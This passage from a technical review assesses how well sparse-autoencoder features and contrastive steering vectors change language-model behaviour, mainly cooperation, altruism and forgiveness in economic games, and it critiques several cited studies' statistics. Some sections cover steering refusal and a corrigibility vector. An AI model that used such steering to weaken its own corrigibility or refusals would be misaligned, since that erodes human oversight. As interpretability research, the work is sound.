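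The fourth method is to steer with the feature and measure what happens. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and push hard along the feature's direction. They then check whether the feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens have become more likely. If the best-placed of these tokens has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, the feature's output score is the amount by which steering raises

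(1 − r/V) × p

Computing the output score takes a single run of the model and no examples of the concept. In a sample of 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about 60% scored below 0.01. Without filtering by score, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the feature's top tokens, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 for features scoring above 0.9. Part of this improvement is to be expected because the output score and the measure of success both use the same tokens.

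The output score also suits some concepts better than others. A feature scores high if it makes the model write particular words, so a feature that promotes the word "cooperate" could easily pass without changing any of the model's moves in a game.

### Why a detector may not produce its concept

A feature in layer 8 of one of these models activates on the word "primary", and its logit-lens tokens are also forms of "primary". When Arad and colleagues steered strongly with it, the model repeated "school". The feature seems to represent that the current word is "primary", which later layers use to predict the next word. Another feature, for "contact", made the model write "lenses". Adding the direction to the residual stream affects later layers as if the concept had just appeared in the text, so the model may write something else.

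The encoder and decoder also serve different purposes. How strongly a feature activates depends on its row of W, which is trained to detect when the feature is needed. Steering uses the feature's decoder direction, whose effect depends on how later layers process it. A feature can therefore be an excellent detector but have no useful effect on the output when used for steering.

Arad and colleagues measured detection with an input score, the share of a feature's most activating tokens that also appear in its logit-lens list. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model's layers, input scores were mostly high and output scores were near zero. The last third showed the reverse, and both scores were low in the layers between.

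Bayat and colleagues steered behaviours such as refusal and short-sightedness at layers 12 and 14 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B because the middle layers worked best, even though typical output scores there are close to zero. One possible reason for this mismatch is that the score only measures a feature's effect on the next token, while a behaviour may depend on much further processing. They also steered with many features at once, whereas the output score tests each feature alone.

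### Contrastive vectors and SAE features together

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that passing a contrastive vector through an SAE to find out what it contains gives a misleading list of features. They built a contrastive vector for corrigibility at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and encoded it with an SAE from Gemma Scope. The two most active features had activations of 95.0 and 36.3. When they encoded a vector of zeros, the same two features had activations of 89.1 and 35.9.

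Both results came mostly from the encoder's bias. A contrastive vector is much shorter than a real activation, so it contributes little to the raw scores, and the bias largely determines which features appear. Lengthening the vector doesn't fix this, because real activations share a large component regardless of the text, and the SAE learns biases that cancel it. Suppose this component contributes −86 to a feature's score, the bias contributes +86, and corrigible and uncorrigible texts add 2 and −2 respectively. Subtracting the uncorrigible activation from the corrigible one leaves 4 but removes the −86, so nothing offsets the bias when the SAE encodes the difference. Making the vector ten times longer turns the 4 into 40 but doesn't restore the −86.

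The other problem is that an encoder can't output negative activations. A contrastive vector should contain a negative amount of any feature that is more active on the opposite behaviour. This was true of 51.2% of the features active on either side of Mayne and colleagues' prompts, and the encoder outputs zero for them. It can also give positive activations to features that aren't there. One feature was strongly active only on the uncorrigible prompts, so the vector pointed away from it. A second feature was rarely active on either side, but its direction was nearly opposite to that of the first (a cosine of −0.82), so the vector pointed towards it and the encoder gave it a positive activation.

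Mayne and colleagues suggested encoding the activations first and subtracting afterwards. Bayat and colleagues do this in sparse activation steering:

1. Take pairs of multiple-choice answers, as in contrastive activation addition, and encode the activation for every answer.
2. On each side of the contrast, keep the features that are active in at least a set share of the examples, such as 70%, and average their non-zero levels.
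3. Drop any feature that remains on both sides.
4. Subtract the averages for the opposite behaviour from the averages for the behaviour itself. The result is a list v with a positive or negative amount for each remaining feature.

During generation, they add v to the feature levels of each new token and decode the result:

h′ = D(σ(f + αv)) + (h − ĥ)

D stands for the decoder, and the last term restores what the SAE failed to reconstruct. If σ changed nothing here, the equation would reduce to

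h′ = h + α(v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + vₘdₘ)

which is ordinary steering with a weighted sum of decoder directions. But σ sets negative levels to zero, so the method can remove only as much of a feature as the token contains. An ordinary contrastive vector keeps pushing in the negative direction even when there is nothing left to remove.

If the researchers skipped the filtering and averaged over all the examples, the weighted sum would equal μ⁺ − μ⁻ minus the difference between the two sides' average reconstruction errors. With an accurate SAE, that is almost the plain contrastive vector, so the method mainly adds the chance to select features. If every cooperative text were also polite, a politeness feature could survive the filters, but it would at least appear as a separate entry that a researcher could delete.

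The method worked in Gemma 2 2B. On a four-option version of questions about short-sighted choices, steering at a strength of 2 raised the total probability of the short-sighted options by 34.6 percentage points, and a strength of −2 lowered it by 22.1 points. Steering with only one side of the contrast had weaker effects, which fits Mayne and colleagues' point that the negative amounts matter. Keeping the features common to both sides made little difference because they mostly cancel out. When Bayat and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,000 features to a million, the vectors contained fewer features and generally steered about as well. They interpret this as a sign of purer features, although having fewer features doesn't show that each one matches a single concept.

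### AxBench and the replies

In *AXBENCH* (January 2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared SAE features with other methods on a larger scale, and the features did badly. Their benchmark uses the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (layers 20 and 31). For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features and had a language model write texts that did or didn't contain each concept.

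The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method has to tell text that contains a concept from text that doesn't. The score is the probability that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In steering, the model answers everyday instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on half the instructions and scored the best one on the other half.

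| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe (a trained classifier) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

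These are averages over the four layers. The contrastive vector's lead over the SAE feature is much smaller than the gap between either of them and prompting. In a concept-by-concept comparison, the contrastive vector beat the SAE feature 59% of the time, counting ties as half.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels are partly to blame. Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. A wrong label hurts the SAE more than the other methods, because they work from the label itself or from examples written to fit it. But bad labels can't be the whole explanation, because steering didn't improve when Wu and colleagues ignored Neuronpedia's labels and chose the feature that best detected the concept in 144 labelled examples, even though detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The linear probe was also one of the worst methods at steering despite being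 one of the best at detection.

Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. They repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B and dropped every feature with an output score below 0.1. The average rose to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, about three times Wu and colleagues' 0.191 and 0.140. Only part of that improvement came from the filter. Without it, Arad and colleagues' scores were already higher than Wu and colleagues', at 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge's scores vary. The filter therefore improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. It also removed the concepts whose features failed, while the averages for the other methods include every concept. Prompting still scored above 1.07 at both layers.

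In October 2025, Xie compared single SAE features with contrastive vectors. According to the abstract, SAE features do better on mathematical reasoning and equally well on following instructions. The second claim doesn't fit the JSON test, in which the contrastive vector succeeded 97.6% of the time and the best SAE feature 43.9%. Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt worked 67.1% of the time. For lower-case text, the two steering methods were much closer, at 95.6% and 92.2%, and both did better than an explicit instruction, which worked 80% of the time.

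To get the result in mathematics, Xie had to reduce the steering strength with each new token, because steering with an SAE feature at constant strength often made the model repeat a single word. The strength started at 400 or 600 and fell to about 1 after eight or nine tokens. Steering this way mostly affects how an answer begins, and Xie observes that it works much like adding a guiding word to the prompt.

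Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of AxBench in May 2026. They matched features to Stack Exchange tags and set a separate strength for each feature. SAE steering in Gemma 2 9B then scored close to LoRA, though still below prompting. But they applied an output-score filter and kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result shows that some features in the dictionary steer well. A researcher who wants to steer towards cooperation needs a good feature for that concept, and the dictionary may not contain one.

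A test from September 2026 casts doubt on the output score. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an automated agent that interprets each feature from both the text that activates it and the changes it causes in the output. A language model then judges from this description whether the feature is likely to steer well. On 500 AxBench concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this filter beat Arad and colleagues' output-score filter by 30.5%, averaged over different numbers of retained concepts, and beat using no filter by 23.2%, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. The score was 0.140 without a filter and about 0.17 with the better one. Prompting scored 0.731 at the same layer in Wu and colleagues' tests.

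Methods that combine many features look more promising. Liu and colleagues took contrastive differences in SAE feature space, much as in sparse activation steering, and compared them with plain contrastive vectors. In Llama 2 7B, the plain vector raised the success rate for steering sentiment from 38% to 45%, while the four SAE versions reached 45% to 66%. For reducing toxic text, the plain vector reached 68% and the SAE versions 72% to 81%. The gaps were smaller in Gemma 2 2B. On a third task, in which the prompt contradicts what the model has learned, the plain vector reached 60.3%, slightly better than any of the four basic SAE versions.

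Liu and colleagues also tried adding features with decoder directions close to those already chosen, reasoning that SAEs often split one concept among several similar features. This usually improved results by zero to three percentage points. Their experiments used sets of 100 to 1,500 features, so a success is only weak evidence that any single feature matches a concept.

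## Contrastive vectors tested in cooperation games

A vector can make a model sound generous without changing what it does with money, so cooperation vectors need testing in games where the model's own payoff is at stake. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tests vectors for altruism, forgiveness and expectations of other players this way on Qwen 2.5 7B.

### An altruism vector in six games

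Sun and Zhang used a version of the persona recipe. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as giving to charity, volunteering and helping coworkers. They collected answers to each dilemma under five instructions that called for selflessness and five that called for self-interest, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for altruism from 0 to 100. They kept a pair only if the selfless answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored below 50, and built the altruism vector from those pairs at layer 20 of 28.

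The steered model then played the Dictator, Trust and Ultimatum games, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and two other games. In one, two players each take up to 100 fish from a shared lake, and the stock collapses if they take more than 100 in total. In the other, the Apology game, the model has previously cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay in reparations.

Without steering, the model gave away an average of $15 out of $100 in the Dictator game. Steering at a strength of 3, which moves the activation by three times the average difference between a selfless and a self-interested answer, raised this to $55. Offers also rose in the Ultimatum and Apology games, and the model cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At higher strengths, the model used grandiose language, sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and gave reasons that didn't match its choices.

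Steering also changed the model's explanations. In the Dictator game, the word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per response at a steering strength of 3 and almost never without steering. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at a strength of −3, compared with 0.2 times without steering.

These results are more encouraging than the gambling experiments of Kocielnik and colleagues, in which vectors built from personality descriptions changed questionnaire answers but not play. This is perhaps because deciding how much money to give a stranger resembles a dilemma about charity more than turning over cards resembles a description of an adventurous person. But Sun and Zhang report no comparison with random vectors, so we don't know how much of the $40 increase a random vector of the same size would have produced. Repeating the test with differently worded games would also help, since *Benevolent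 Dictators?* (2025) warns that slight changes to a prompt can significantly change a model's decisions.

### Steering away from altruism

Negative steering worked much less well. The model became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but below that its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games went up again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, so that steering away from altruism doesn't necessarily make the model more selfish.

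A simpler explanation for the weak effect is that the model had little room to become more selfish. A player who gives $15 can give at most $15 less, but $85 more. Sun and Zhang's measurements support this, because instructions to be selfish barely changed the model's altruism ratings or its activations along the vector, compared with giving no instruction. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, found something similar with four open models in one-shot games. An instruction to avoid unequal outcomes shifted choices by an average of 64 percentage points in the games where it favoured one action, while an instruction to maximise one's own payoff shifted them by only 9.

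Lack of room can't explain why offers rose again at steering strengths below −2. Steering may have damaged the model, since coherence also fell at large strengths, and a damaged model might well offer a middling amount. Comparison with a random vector of the same length would have helped test this explanation too.

The asymmetry isn't universal. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a vector derived from the Dictator game raised investment in the Trust game from 16.4% of the stake to 43.2%, and its negative lowered investment to 2.8%.

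### Sounding forgiving and acting on it

Sun and Zhang tested the forgiveness vector in eight scenarios, most of which gave the model a history with a partner who had let it down. The judge rated the steered answers more forgiving in all eight scenarios, but the model's choices became less forgiving in several.

In one scenario the partner had taken $15 more than its fair share from a common pool, and the model could pay $5 to make the partner lose $15. Steering towards forgiveness made the model's choices more punitive. In the Trust game, with a partner who had previously returned nothing, the unsteered model tended to sympathise with the partner and focus on what an investment might earn. With strong steering towards forgiveness, it talked about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious sum of about $30.

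This may be partly due to the instructions used to create the vector. The forgiving ones mention restoring broken trust and rebuilding relationships after serious violations. Steering toward this language could also keep the model focused on the betrayal, and people rebuilding trust usually start small.

Altruism steering produced a similar but smaller gap between ratings and choices. In the Apology game, ratings tripled between strengths of 0 and 5, while the amount paid rose by only half. GPT-4.1-mini rated the whole answer, including its justification, and also selected the answers used to build the vector, so steering may simply produce language that this model rates highly. Sun and Zhang used the same model to extract the choices, but reading a dollar amount from a response leaves much less room for interpretation.

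### Expectations of other players

Sun and Zhang also built vectors from texts that were optimistic or pessimistic about how altruistic or forgiving other people are. They rewrote the games so that the model had to predict the other player's move, for example how much a Dictator would give it. The expectation vectors changed these predictions more, and more consistently in the intended direction, than the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did.

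They conclude that the model represents its own altruism and its expectations of others in partly distinct ways, which would matter to anyone using both vectors together. But each kind of vector might simply work best on the sort of task it came from, since the expectation vectors come from texts that make predictions and the others from texts that mostly give advice. A better test of whether the two are separate would be to use the expectation vectors in the original games and check whether the model's own giving stays the same.

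### A gender vector in the Dictator game

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) tried to change how a social attribute affects giving. Llama 3.1 8B played a man or a woman with $20 to divide. Ma subtracted the average activation for male players from the average for female players, then removed the parts of this difference that overlapped with age and two features of the game. Ma kept only the component of the result along a second vector, the average activation when the model gave $10 minus the average when it gave nothing. The steering vector therefore always lay along the second vector, and gender determined only its length and sign.

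Ma tested 61 strengths, from −30 to 30, at each of 31 layers, with 1,000 games for every combination. In 320 of the 1,891 combinations, the player's gender had a statistically significant effect on whether the model gave anything. Female players gave more often in 315 of these, even at many negative strengths. The correlation between strength and effect was below 0.05 in absolute value.

The results look much like what we'd expect if steering did nothing, although the paper concludes that steering can substantially change the relationship between gender and giving. In the unsteered games, the regression coefficient for female players was 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.19. If the true effect is close to that estimate, repeating the unsteered experiment would give a significant result about a fifth of the time, nearly always a positive one. With steering, Ma got a significant result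 17% of the time. The number of games per 1,000 that passed an arithmetic check had a standard deviation of 15.3 across the combinations, and chance alone would give 15.4.

A likely reason is that the steering was too weak. Ma describes the gender vector's effect along the giving direction as minuscule, so even multiplying the vector by 30 may not move the model much.

### Which models cooperate, and when

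*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) examines a model's internals as it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in a single round of this game is for both players to defect. The October 2026 version of the paper corrects several errors in earlier versions, including a test of individual attention heads in which the code never altered the model's activations.

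The models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves, with the payoffs in the table near the start of this report. When the prompt asked for a one-word answer, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B cooperated in every round of every run. Llama 3 8B cooperated in about 2% of rounds. All four had instructions to act rationally and maximise their own total payoff, and their prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Llama 3 8B's behaviour resembles an earlier finding by Fontana and colleagues, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that Llama 3 exploits its opponent unless the opponent always cooperates.

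Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat constant cooperation as a failure to play the equilibrium. That is true of a single round, but the prompt mentions "many rounds" and doesn't say when they end. Suppose each round has a probability δ of being followed by another, and both players will defect forever once either has defected. Cooperating throughout earns 3 per round, while defecting now earns 5 once and 1 per round afterwards. Neither player gains by defecting if

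3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which holds whenever δ is at least one half. The larger models may therefore have been playing quite sensibly.

Their cooperation was less stable when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Under that prompt, Llama 3 70B defected almost all the time, and the two Qwen models cooperated in roughly 22% and 15% of rounds on average, with large differences between runs.

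### Reading the choice layer by layer

To see how the choice forms, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the logit lens to the residual stream instead of to a decoder direction. After each layer, they converted the activation at the last token of the prompt directly into token scores, and compared only the scores for the two actions:

P(Cooperate) = e^(s_C) / (e^(s_C) + e^(s_D))

where s_C and s_D are the scores for "Cooperate" and "Defect". After the last layer, this equals the model's actual relative preference between the two words.

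The main results are averages over 50 prompts in which both players had defected for 5 to 24 rounds. In Llama 3 8B, "Defect" was more likely than "Cooperate" up to layer 23, counting from 0 to 31. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.952 at layer 30, but the final layer reduced it to 0.393, so the model ended up favouring defection. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a cooperative override and the fall a correction.

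Llama 3 70B rose similarly, to 0.970, but ended at 0.821. Qwen 2.5 72B dropped to 0.131 in its middle layers, reached 0.970 near the end and finished at 0.589. In an older measurement, the Llama 3 8B base model, which has had no instruction tuning, rose to about 0.99 and did not fall. If the corrected procedure gives the same result, the tendency towards "Cooperate" comes from pretraining, and instruction tuning suppresses it.

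Lekeas and Stamatopoulos misread their own scale when they argue that the size of the final correction explains which models cooperate. They base this on the final values of 0.393, 0.589 and 0.821, which put the models in the same order as their play with step-by-step reasoning. They score play by its distance from equilibrium, so 0 means that both players always defect and 2 means that both always cooperate. Llama 3 70B, which has the highest final value, scored 0.00 with reasoning. They count this as full cooperation, but it means that the model cooperated least.

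There are two further reasons for caution about the lens. First, the prompts ask the model to reason before answering, so its next word won't normally be an action. Unsteered, Llama 3 8B continued with "Please respond with your answer", so the lens was comparing two words that the model wasn't about to write. Second, Llama 3 8B's lens curve hardly changed when its cooperation rose from 2% to 100%, after the researchers removed the name of the game and had the model always choose its most probable token.

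### Steering and clamping

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also intervened in Llama 3 8B with a contrastive vector taken from layer 22 and scaled to length 1. In the steering experiment, they added it at layers 20, 22 and 24 for every token. A strength of −5 lowered the probability of "Cooperate" from 0.393 to 0.005, while a strength of 5 raised it only to 0.509. The probability reached 0.821 at a strength of 10, where the model's text was already visibly worse, and 0.974 at 15.

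They suggest that their findings explain why positive steering worked better for Sun and Zhang, since a positive push amplifies an active process while a negative one can only suppress it. But in their own experiment, the negative push was far more effective at the same strength. Together with the Trust game result above, this suggests that which direction works better depends on the model, the vector and how the model behaves before steering.

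Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also clamped the vector, as researchers do with SAE features. Instead of a feature's activation level, they fixed the activation's component along the vector, v·h, at a value c:

h′ = h + (c − v·h)v

Steering was applied only at layer 22 and only to the last token of the prompt. As c increased from −30 to 30, the probability of "Cooperate" rose steadily from 0.000 to 0.925, and the text stayed fluent throughout. Steering one token at one layer does much less damage to the text than steering every token at three layers.

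To test whether this direction was special, they computed three new vectors from fresh prompts and drew three random ones. The table shows the probability of "Cooperate" when they clamped each direction to the two extremes.

| Direction | Clamped to −30 | Clamped to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| New vector A | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| New vector B | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| New vector C | 0.034 | 0.206 |
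| Random vector 1 | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random vector 2 | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Random vector 3 | 0.858 | 0.038 |

The vectors computed from the new prompts were nearly identical to one another, with cosines of at least 0.978, but their cosines with the original vector were at most 0.016, about what we'd expect from random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The pairs of new prompts differ in whether the opponent has been cooperating or defecting, so the new vectors may represent the opponent's record more than the model's own inclination to cooperate.

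Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the original direction is privileged because clamping works on it and barely works on the new ones. This is hard to accept because two of the three random directions changed the probability by 0.68 and 0.82, compared with 0.93 for the original. Those changes had the opposite sign, but the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. Ordinary steering had the same problem, as the first random vector, with its sign reversed, gave a probability of 0.739 at a strength of 5 and 0.006 at −10.

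The original vector has the largest effect in the table, but three random vectors are too few to show how unusual it is. A push of 30 in many directions may be enough to change how this model compares the two words.

### A disposition or a word

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined whether a vector like this makes the model more cooperative or only makes the word "Cooperate" more likely. They changed the wording of the game in steps while keeping its structure. They removed the sentence about the equilibrium, then removed the game's name, then doubled each payoff and added 1, and finally renamed the actions Circle and Square. The table gives one player's average cooperation rate.

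| Version of the game | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No equilibrium stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, new payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models almost always cooperated when one option was called "Cooperate", and did so much less often when it wasn't. Llama 3 8B instead defected when the game was presented as the Prisoner's Dilemma and often cooperated when it wasn't, which suggests it had learned that defecting is the expected move in that game. With the neutral labels, the late rise in its lens curve also disappeared, and the curve peaked at layer 8 and fell to 0.150 by the last layer.

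The result from a single disguised game might be a fluke, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 more games with random payoffs and the same neutral labels. Six were social dilemmas, in which each player has a dominant action but both would do better if neither took it. The three larger models cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds in these six games. In one of them, mutual cooperation would have raised the players' payoffs from 1 and 3 to 4 and 8, yet Llama 3 70B cooperated 35% of the time, Qwen 2.5 32B 11% and Qwen 2.5 72B never.

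The random games also rule out the idea that good strategic play was obscured by the word "Cooperate". Qwen 2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, Qwen 2.5 32B in 17%, Llama 3 8B in 8% and Llama 3 70B in none. The lens curves for six of the games depended on which label came first in the prompt, and the final preference followed whichever action the players had been repeating.

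This is good evidence that the models' unsteered cooperation depends on words. It is weaker evidence about the steering vector, because Lekeas and Stamatopoulos never steered the model in a game with neutral labels. The most direct test would be to steer the model in games where the cooperative action is called Circle half of the time and Square the other half. If steering still increased cooperation, the vector couldn't just be promoting a word.

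The researchers tested the vector in the Stag Hunt, where two players who both choose Stag get 4 each, a player who chooses Stag alone gets nothing, and a player who chooses Hare always gets 3. Stag is the cooperative choice, but positive steering moved Llama 3 8B towards Hare. The researchers point out that the vector therefore can't encode only the word "Defect". It also doesn't seem to encode a general disposition to cooperate.

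Ferraz and colleagues offer another way to separate a choice from its label. They estimated a direction for how strongly a game's payoffs favour an action, and then removed the part of it that favours one answer letter over the other:

v′ = v − (v·ℓ)ℓ

where ℓ is a vector of length 1 that separates the two letters. In their Qwen 2.5 models, steering with the original direction worked at both layers they tested. Without the letter component, the effect at layer 79 nearly vanished, while the effect at layer 65 largely survived. The late effect was mostly a push on the answer letter, and the earlier one seems to have involved the payoffs. Their vector steers towards a player's own advantage, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting, but the same subtraction would work for a cooperation vector.

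The surviving effect was a shift in the model's relative preference between the answers. When Ferraz and colleagues had the models generate their choices, the effect was 0.068, compared with 0.027 for a random direction, and both confidence intervals included zero. In Llama 3.1, a random direction also changed the preferences, much as in the clamping experiment with Llama 3 8B. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also measured preferences and didn't test whether steering changes the moves a model makes. Of these studies, Sun and Zhang's gives the clearest evidence that a contrastive vector changes what a model chooses, but it covers only one model, with 7 billion parameters.

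### What happens over many rounds

Even a reliable effect on one decision may not last in a repeated game, where each player's moves depend on what the other has done. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired their four unsteered models in every combination. Any two of the larger models cooperated in all 50 rounds, but whenever Llama 3 8B was one of the players, both players defected in nearly every round. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points a round and mutual defection earned 1, so each player in the games with Llama 3 8B scored about 50 points instead of the 150 they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

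The larger models cooperated until they met a player who defected, and then defected too. The paper calls this contagion in mixed populations, although every game had just two players. A tit-for-tat player would do roughly the same, and the behavior protected the models from exploitation. It also shows that the word "Cooperate" didn't make them cooperate unconditionally.

The model makes a single decision in each of Sun and Zhang's games. Even in their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt describes the earlier rounds and the model chooses only the next move. So we don't know whether a model steered towards altruism would keep giving to a partner who takes advantage of it, or stop as the larger models did. If it kept giving, it would be easy to exploit, but if it stopped, one defector could undo the effect of the steering.

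## Sparse autoencoder features tested in cooperation games

A contrastive vector for altruism captures everything that separated the selfless texts from the selfish ones, so it's hard to say which part of it changed the model's play. An SAE feature should be easier to interpret, because researchers can look up the text that activates it. If adding a "trust" feature made a model cooperate, that would at least suggest why. Two studies explore this idea, one steering with a single feature at a time and the other with hundreds at once.

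### Two investments and 64 histories

*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) presents the Prisoner's Dilemma as a choice between two investments. If both players choose "project green", each earns $5, and if both choose "project blue", each earns $3. If they choose differently, the player who chose blue earns $7 and the other earns nothing. Green is cooperation and blue is defection, but the prompt uses neither word.

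In a preliminary experiment, Mixtral 8x7B played 250 games of up to 50 rounds against an opponent that moved at random. Even when the opponent cooperated every time, Mixtral defected in about 20% of rounds in some games and about 80% in others. The prompt was the same in every game, and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, was very low. Perhaps one early random move set the pattern for the rest of a game.

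The steering experiments avoid this problem by fixing the first three rounds, so the model chooses only the fourth move. With two players and two possible moves each, three rounds give 2⁶ = 64 histories. Chojnacki measures the probability that the model's next word is "blue", averaged equally over all 64. The partner has defected at least once in 56 of them, so a feature that lowers this average may make the model more forgiving, or easier to exploit, without making it less likely to defect first.

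The first model was Gemma 2B, whose SAE has 16,384 features. Chojnacki tested the 2,339 that were active on at least one token of the prompt, adding and subtracting each one after every history. This took almost 300,000 predictions. Steering with an unrelated feature could easily make the model predict a word that had nothing to do with the game. Chojnacki therefore looked for steering strengths for each model that kept nearly all of the probability on "green" and "blue".

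Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B then went through similar tests. The table gives the average probability of defection for some of the features the paper highlights.

| Feature | Model | Unsteered | Feature added | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Gemma 2B | 55% | 23% | 95% |
| Blue | Gemma 2B | 55% | 80% | 4% |
| Sacrifice | Gemma 2B | 55% | 22% | 69% |
| Trust | Gemma 2B | 55% | 47% | 50% |
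| Environment | Gemma 2 2B | 55% | 34% | 84% |
| Environment | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 42% | 95% |
| Good faith | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 47% | 75% |

Adding the good-faith feature lowers defection by about 23 percentage points from the unsteered rate of about 70%, and subtracting it raises defection by about 5. The 28-point reduction reported in the abstract is the gap between these two conditions. The 47-point gap for "sacrifice" is likewise the sum of a 33-point fall and a 14-point rise.

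Even the direction of the good-faith effect is uncertain. The figures above come from the paper's main text, but its appendix swaps them, which would mean that adding the feature makes Llama 3 8B defect more. We can't tell from the feature's label which version is right, because the feature activates on both "good faith" and "bad faith". The appendix also swaps the two figures for "trust", but this matters less because those figures are so close.

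### A clear label and a weak effect

The trust feature activates almost entirely on mentions of trust, but steering with it barely changed the model's choices. The model defected slightly less often than it did without steering, whether Chojnacki added or subtracted the feature, so even this small change probably has little to do with trust.

Chojnacki points out that the trust feature isn't active on the game prompt. That alone can't explain the failure, because steering adds the feature's decoder direction even when the feature is inactive. It seems more likely that later layers don't turn this direction into a preference for one colour over the other. Another trust feature might work better, since Jørgensen and Hansen found that how researchers label features strongly affects how well the chosen ones steer.

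The sacrifice feature has a less specific meaning, since it also activates on text about hope, victims and opposition to violence. For some histories, steering more strongly with it didn't steadily increase the effect. Chojnacki prefers features with a single meaning, such as good faith, because a mixed feature may steer the model towards an unintended concept. This is a sensible precaution, but of these two features, only sacrifice worked in Gemma 2B.

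### The colour of cooperation

The features for "green" and "blue" served as a check that steering worked. They shifted Gemma 2B's choices by 72 and 76 points, more than any feature in the table with a moral-sounding label. This is unsurprising, since a feature that makes the word "green" more likely will produce more cooperation when the cooperative option is called "green".

The same explanation may account for the effect of the environment feature, which Chojnacki describes as an unexpected concept found in both model families. It shifted Llama 3 8B's choices by 53 points, nearly twice the gap for good faith. Text about the environment often uses "green", so adding this feature may simply favour the greener-sounding project.

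Green always means cooperation in Chojnacki's prompt. Swapping the labels in half of the games, as suggested earlier for Circle and Square, would show whether a feature promotes a colour rather than cooperation. The sacrifice and good-faith features need this test too, since a concept can be associated with a colour less obviously than the environment is with green.

Testing thousands of features also makes it likely that some labels will match their effects by chance. If one in a hundred of the 2,339 features had a label that sounded relevant to cooperation, there would be about 23 of them, and the most effective would look impressive even if labels and effects were unrelated. Chojnacki hypothesises that steering with the good-faith feature may generalise beyond this game. Trying the feature in a game with different wording would test this hypothesis, and it would also be a fairer test of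 the label.

### Selecting features with one changed word

In the October 2026 version of *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Shuhuai Zhang and colleagues start from a difference in behaviour and look for the features behind it. They use the Dictator game with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has $100 to divide and must answer with a whole number.

The researchers take the ten most likely next tokens, keep those that are valid amounts, and average the amounts, weighted by probability, instead of sampling answers. If "0" had a probability of 0.6 and "50" had 0.4, the average gift would be $20.

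They use TopK autoencoders whose dictionaries have 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers, or about 262,000 at each layer. The selection works as follows:

1. Run the game with the prompt "You are a generous decision maker" and again with "selfish" in place of "generous". At each layer, subtract the selfish activation from the generous one at the last token. Call the difference δ.
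2. Score each feature by how far δ points along its decoder direction, Aᵢ = δ · dᵢ.
3. Repeat this with eight variations, which change the sum of money, use words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", or rephrase the task. Drop any feature that is inactive under both prompts of a pair, or whose score changes sign.
4. Rank the remaining features by the average size of their scores and keep those at the top.

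This gave 2,048 features. Changing only one word removes most of the confounds that affect longer contrasting texts. The variations help remove features that depend on a particular amount, such as a feature for "50", which describes an equal split of $100 but not of $128.

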